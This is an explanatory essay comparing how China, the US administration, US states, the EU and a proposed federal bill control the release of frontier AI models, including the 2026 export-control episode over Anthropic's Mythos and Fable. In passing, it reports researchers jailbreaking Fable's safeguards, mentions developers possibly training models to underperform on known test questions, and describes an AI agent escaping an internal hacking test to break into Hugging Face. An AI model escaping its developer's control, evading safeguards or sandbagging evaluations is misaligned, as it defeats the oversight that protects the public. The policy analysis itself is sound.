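Apple's experience suggests that officials consider more than the published test. In February 2025, Apple and Alibaba announced a deal to bring AI features to iPhones in China. By June, their applications had stalled at the CAC because of tensions between China and the United States, according to two people cited by the Financial Times (summarised in The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*). Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that the features won clearance in July 2026, with Baidu as a second partner. In November, Apple completed a further filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*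 (2026).

Apple's wait lasted more than a year, compared with the usual two to five months. The evidence for a political motive comes from two anonymous sources, and Apple may have changed the product in the meantime. But none of the 31 risks concerns trade relations, and because the CAC published no reasons, nobody can rule out that it used the delay as leverage.

### Content control and safety

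Political control of content explains most of the system's design. This is why the rules cover services that can influence public opinion, rather than models above a certain size, and exempt models that the public cannot use. The weekly keyword updates let censors keep up with the news. After launch, companies stay in contact with the CAC much as social media platforms do. All of Bit Wise's interviewees thought content was the main concern.

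Other requirements concern safety in a broader sense. Companies must check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and keep the systems that train a model separate from those that serve users. They must also get consent to train on personal data and add protections where a service gives medical information or helps run critical infrastructure.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese regulators rarely emphasise these dangers, and that leading Chinese models' poor results on tests for them have drawn little official response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that officials could extend the existing assessments to severe threats. The most useful parts of the assessments for this purpose would be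 officials' access to models before release and their ability to delay a launch. The assessments would need different tests and would also have to cover internal use.

This limits what the 1,245 clearances can prove about licensing frontier models. They show that a government can process hundreds of individual applications a year when it publishes a test and applicants do most of the work. Checking a chatbot's answers is also much easier than working out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Even so, one lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting full review to riskier models. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the technical material companies send them.

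### Where the law is heading

The national standard covers every stage of a service, from collecting training data to monitoring after launch. The CAC's testing still lacks an explicit legal basis. A full AI law could provide one, and might also set deadlines or require reasons for refusals.

Recent changes have mostly expanded the system. The revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation" for AI, as quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. Draft rules from December 2025 required registration for services that imitate human personalities, and the CAC cleared one such service in September or October 2026.

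Agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, are harder to fit into a system of keyword lists and question banks. The CAC and two other agencies have issued joint guidance on them. ChinaTalk expects the CAC to rely on stricter liability, punishing companies when their agents do something officials dislike. Regulators would then not have to predict every kind of misbehaviour before release, but companies would still have to guess what officials might punish.

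## The United States in 2026: release by executive permission

In the summer of 2026, American officials also began deciding when individual AI models could go on sale. Unlike China's regulators, who started from a filing requirement in a published rule, the Trump administration started from an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days after the order, it used export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

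The immediate cause was Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic shared a preview with 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems. When it planned to add 70 more, the White House objected, although it had no procedure yet for controlling who could use a model. It cited national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the new organisations and the government.

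### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Most of it concerns protecting government computers and critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a review of new models. They had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government and selected organisations, called trusted partners, access to models before general release.

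The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the model can then stay with those partners alone, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before selling it to the public.

Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, so the Commerce Department could still demand a licence under those powers without breaching the disclaimer. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagreed could not use the order as grounds to sue.

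The administration had little choice but to call the review voluntary. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that a mandatory system would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order cites no such statute. Mark and Scher had also found no agency with the power to require review of AI models in general.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a major developer might decline to take part in a voluntary review, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding, and collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers.

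### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber-defence could use it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item or use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)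 reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government did not at first publish the letter or its reasons.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

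If that is right, the letter kept almost nothing from hackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the officials may have worried less about these tasks than about what else the same trick might unlock. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a broad enough "jailbreak", or method of bypassing safeguards, could turn one into something close to the other. Anthropic says nobody had found such a jailbreak, though it thinks making a model completely resistant to them is probably impossible.

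The two sides then negotiated for more than two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos but did not address Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

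Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more of the harmless requests that people make when writing and debugging code. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, share its reports on hackers before publishing them, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of these promises extended work that had been under way for nearly two years.

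Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only that the model would be hard for hostile states to misuse, but the phrase is broad enough to cover almost any government demand.

### OpenAI's limited launch

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to open them to everyone at once, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that began "Bad news" and promised general availability as fast as possible. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

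Sources differ slightly on how much control officials had over the customer list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the first customers as entities that the federal government had vetted. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Officials may have approved each name or just received the list.

OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. Unlike Anthropic, it had received a request instead of a legal order:

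| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government used | Export licence requirement | Export licence requirement | Request to the developer |
| When it took effect | Three days after release | Three days after release | Before launch |
| Who could use the model | Nobody | Nobody at first, then over 100 US organisations | A small group of partners |
| When the restriction ended | June 30 | June 30, though Anthropic kept access limited | July 8, when Axios reported clearance |

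OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost access without notice to one they were already using. OpenAI might have refused the request if the Commerce Department had not just shut down a competitor's best models.

### How using a model became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under detailed regulations. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

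BIS has regularly used is-informed letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows.

Mayer Brown reports that the letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. To get from these powers to the shutdown of Fable, the government had to take three steps that it had not taken before:

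1. **The model had to be a controlled item.** An earlier rule, issued in January 2025 under President Biden, covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it and then moved to rescind it. The letter applied to the models themselves. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.
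2. **Using the model had to be an export.** A Fable customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June.
3. **The risk had to justify a worldwide ban.** The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. The letter applied to every foreign person, so a Canadian accountant needed a licence as much as a Chinese intelligence officer did.

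The second step is the weakest. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and that BIS has not treated merely potential access to technology as a release. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

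The government has a stronger argument about the danger itself. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The interim power also exists for technologies too new to be on any list. But even if the risk was real, Congress may not have given BIS the power to address it this way.

BIS could have used a more general method. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control in a holding category for newly identified items. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence.

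### Few checks on the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application. Imposing the requirement on Anthropic was therefore procedurally easier than licensing a single foreign customer would have been.

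Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told her, but on an evaluation of the risks. He said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models.

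According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's explanation, unless CAISI tested the old safeguards only after the letter, or officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for such a model. The government could clear this up by publishing its assessment.

Members of both parties complained. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected more rules on frontier releases.

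Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable, had employees in Canada who could no longer use it. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company asked a federal court to cancel the letter and block its enforcement, arguing in part that the letter exceeded the government's powers under the statute. It is unclear how the case ended. Once the Commerce Department lifted the controls, the government could argue that nothing was left for a judge to decide, and courts often dismiss cases for that reason. A short restriction can therefore end without a ruling on whether it was legal, leaving officials free to try the same thing again.

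### The unpublished framework

The order set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. On August 3, the White House announced that it had met the deadline but gave no details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went through the framework with a select group of companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that uninvited companies knew nothing about what it contained.

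The secrecy went further than the order required. A White House official acknowledged that only the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified, but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Officials from several offices carry out the review together, so no single agency is responsible for it. They asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

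During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees" would have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict some internal use, which Helen Toner had worried a check at release would miss. It would also keep a company from using its best model in its own research for up to a month.

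The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' sources added that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but not one that others have downloaded. One practical argument for it is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Reviewing only American open models might just send users to Chinese ones. But the exemption means an American developer could avoid review by publishing its weights.

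The case for keeping the benchmark secret is stronger. Developers could train a model to do badly on known questions, and the questions themselves might help hackers. A capability test also suits the problem better than a published computing threshold. Tech Policy Press notes that developers can stay below such a threshold, or make a finished model more capable with further training that uses little computation. It recommends using any trigger, secret or not, only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities and for changes after training. None of this justifies hiding the deadlines, the grounds for a decision or the way to challenge one.

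### Where things stood in early December

In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan reported that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the August preview. CBS News found the framework still unreleased on September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Since then, there has been no public sign that the administration has published or withdrawn it.

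The administration then turned to a different voluntary arrangement, an accord on what Trump called "self-policing", which he and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and have a committee of its board read the results. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that legislators might eventually turn the steps into law.

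A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One leader, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks to the government.

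On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule, which Stan (2026) gives in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its first board review. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to an accord that is still nonbinding.

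The accord looks more like a general rule than the June interventions did, because all six companies accept the same published steps and none needs clearance for a particular model. But it does not replace the August framework or change the Commerce Department's claim that it can control access to models. In early December 2026, the procedure for releasing American developers' most capable closed models was therefore still secret, although the developers had made public promises about how they manage safety.

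### Is it a licensing system?

The administration's formal answer is the order's disclaimer that developers choose whether to submit a model and that no rule requires them to wait for approval. Officials can also point out that they acted against a specific danger, reported by a major technology company, in models with unusual hacking abilities. They lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic improved its safeguards. Even the Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

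The critics reply that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just punished another company. The Center argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, and that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything President Biden had proposed.

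Their best evidence is Kessler's answer to Representative Ami Bera, who asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The official who controls those compulsory powers was threatening to use them against companies that decline a voluntary review.

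If the statute covers access to a model, the letter to Anthropic imposed a permit requirement in Biber and Ruhl's sense, because the company now needed a licence for something that had been legal without one the day before. The informal request to OpenAI did not impose such a requirement, but in practice both companies needed officials' agreement before they could sell to everyone.

It is less certain that this has become a permanent system. The public evidence consists mainly of two episodes in June and July, Kessler's answer, and leaked descriptions of a framework, and it is unclear whether companies feel free to ignore that framework. The critics' case would be considerably weaker if a developer released a covered model without a review and suffered no consequences.

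Neither developer defended the way the government had acted. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", a standard it thought the letter failed to meet. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it looked forward to working more closely with the government but still asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process, which suggests that it could not predict what officials would want next time.

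Smaller developers worry about being left out of the reviews. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit their models, or what would happen if they did. Exemption saves them the cost and delay of a review. But customers such as banks and hospitals might come to prefer models that the government has examined, and exempt companies would then lose sales. Whether the savings outweigh the lost sales probably depends on whether officials let companies advertise that they passed.

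Some critics accept the need for review but want a different kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stricter rules, complained that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what it contains. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needs an option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would replace current practice with a statutory process.

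### The test from the charter era

New York's bank scandals involved both bribery and systematic corruption, which is the use of scarce privileges to reward supporters. Both grew where officials controlled something valuable, decided case by case who got it, and did not have to follow a published test.

Those conditions were present in the summer of 2026. It is well documented that the government treated two similar companies differently, stopping one by legal order and slowing the other with a request; that it kept its reasons, its threshold and later its whole framework secret; and that it negotiated terms with Anthropic privately while the company's main product was off the market.

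Anthropic's promises of early access, staff and computing power mostly help the government test models. That makes them more like the fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews than the money and loans that the Bank of America's founders promised New York, which had nothing to do with whether they would run a sound bank. But Congress sets up the drug fees in public, and every applicant pays on known terms. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much computing power Anthropic promised, whether officials asked for it, or whether a smaller developer could have offered the same.

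The trusted partners' early access to Mythos is the closest parallel to the bank shares that New York's commissioners gave to party men. It lets partners find holes in their own software before attackers do, and perhaps before their competitors find theirs. In June, Anthropic described the first group of partners as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which is a sensible reason to choose them. But the criteria are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether similar organisations were turned down.

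Early access has also been much less scarce than a bank charter. Fable came back to all users after 18 days of controls, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 12 days after its partners got it. A few weeks' head start is valuable in cybersecurity but is a poor basis for a lasting system of political rewards, unless officials keep models with the partners for much longer, which the order would let them do.

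The accusations of favouritism and retaliation, by contrast, concern motives. There is no public evidence that anyone paid for a decision or that party loyalty decided who got access. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases that the system would allow. In one, the Republican National Committee gets a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee waits. In the other, a president approves a company in which his family has invested.

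Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent advocate of open models, met Trump and Lutnick in late July, the week officials were completing the framework that exempts open models. Huang may have influenced the exemption, but lobbying for a rule that benefits a whole class of developers, including Nvidia's Chinese rivals, is different from buying permission for one company.

The suspicion of retaliation against Anthropic is better supported. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two sides were still in court over the designation. Officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If weaker models from other companies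 could do everything described in Amazon's report, as Anthropic claims, it is fair to ask why only Anthropic got a letter.

Other facts count against retaliation. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, though it had no comparable dispute with that company. It also restored Anthropic's models fairly quickly, and Mythos was more dangerous than most models. The administration could have sent the same letter because it feared the model or because it wanted to punish Anthropic, and there is no good way to tell which without the government's risk assessment.

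Anthropic also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to safety. Bove points out that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off. These concerns could affect the negotiations even if officials never mentioned them.

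## General rules for frontier developers

When the export controls on its models ended in June 2026, Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. California and the European Union already had such laws, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Under all four, a developer above a threshold must assess severe risks and report serious incidents, but it can release a model without prior approval.

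### Four laws without a permit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on it no later than its release. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally, and protects model weights from theft. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

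SB 53 covers only very large harms, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, which a check at release would not cover.

New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, follows the same general design. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting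 in 2028.

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, and must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

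The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused and has to show its compliance another way. Signatories send the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give state officials.

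The table compares three of these laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for systemic-risk models | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue | Same as California | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over three years |
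| Safety framework | Public | Public | Filed with the Commission under the code | Public |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Yearly, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
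| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) | Not law |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. The American fines are too small to deter a company of that size, so the state laws probably depend more on publicity and on employees who report problems.

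### Early evidence from California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies choose their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check. The law is partly a way to gather evidence for later laws.

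Very little of that evidence is public yet. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports until January 2027. The Carnegie study, published in November 2026, is mainly a guide to carrying out the law. It shows that officials still have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports. The study concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluators and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

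In the clearest public dispute so far, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level in case the model acted against its developer's wishes, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods.

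This illustrates the most common objection to SB 53, that developers write their own standards. A company that writes its own rule can also explain afterwards what it meant, and a vague promise is less risky for it than a precise one. Still, outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework, and they could not have made a similar complaint about the secret framework for federal reviews.

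### Why regulate developers instead of models?

SB 53 combines a test for the model with a test for the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on the company test. They argue that training computation is a poor guide to danger, partly because a model can become more capable by spending longer on each answer, without more training. Many risks also come from how a company operates, such as how well it guards its weights, rather than from the features of one product. Rules for big companies also spare start-ups and the many businesses that merely use AI.

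An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent, which combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased OpenAI model, had escaped during an internal test of its hacking abilities. A regulator that examined models only at release would not yet have seen the unreleased model, but a rule about how developers run dangerous tests would have applied.

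Choosing a good test for which companies to cover is hard, though. A draft statute by Ball covers developers whose AI systems average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year. This threshold suits harms that spread through mass use, but it could miss a company that sold a very dangerous model to a few dozen customers, as Anthropic first did with Mythos, unless the company also had a popular product. Research spending is a better sign of what a developer might build, but a test based on it would miss a small team that finds a cheaper method.

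All of these thresholds will become outdated, and the laws differ in how easily officials can change them. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations if it is dangerous enough. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

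### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create a national version of the state laws, run by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each tier of developers has all the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
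|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model by its release, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A public framework, a yearly audit, registration, and quarterly reports on internal risks |
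| Very large | Has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would therefore have no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. This is a serious gap in a bill about catastrophic risk, because a model can be dangerous before it earns any money.

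The bill partly addresses the complaint that developers write their own standards. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage, and would then review them every year. Auditors would check whether each large developer had kept to its framework. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would publish the audit report within 30 days, though it could redact trade secrets and security details.

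### Registration

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued for registration, saying that a government should know which large models exist and what they can do before it decides how to regulate them. Registration also gives officials somebody to call in an emergency. It puts little burden on developers, and it can be introduced before anyone knows what a safe model looks like.

The FRONTIER Act would create a more limited register. It would list companies instead of models, and companies would provide only their names and addresses, their main owners and three contacts. A large developer could not legally train or operate a frontier model without filing the form and paying a fee. But the fine for breaking this rule would be only $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Customers would have no duty to check the register, so it would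 not work as the "off-switch" that Hadfield describes.

One advantage of the thin form is that an American agency would find it harder to turn into a review. Chinese officials did that with their filing requirement by adding tests and withholding acceptance, but this bill lists what the form must contain and does not mention any power to reject it.

### Licensed private verifiers

An audit can show whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the framework is any good. For the largest developers, the bill would have independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary, judge the framework itself. Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar scheme. Proponents hope that competition among verifiers will produce better tests, and that private firms can pay for experts whom a government agency could not afford.

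To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It would then assess its client developer, including the developer's internal use of models, at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to say which recommended fixes it would make, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether those fixes were enough. The developer would send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

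Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This goal is sensible but hard to test, since Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence just because one was more optimistic about the benefits.

A negative report from a verifier would also have limited consequences. The bill would fine a developer for refusing access or misleading officials, but it sets no specific fine for rejecting a verifier's advice. Later regulations might make some fixes compulsory. Emergency orders would be available only if the risk was imminent. Developers might therefore be able to keep selling the many models that a verifier considers too risky but not immediately dangerous.

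Verifiers may also become too friendly with the companies they assess, since each developer would choose its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities while being paid by the issuers. To guard against this, the bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and the Government Accountability Office to report every year on their independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if it had failed to warn that a model it verified was inadequately protected.

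However, the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only people seriously injured through a verifier's wilful misconduct, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and a verifier that had followed the regulations could not be held liable. Some protection may be necessary, because few small firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill would leave licensing as the main check on careless work, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if there are only two or three verifiers.

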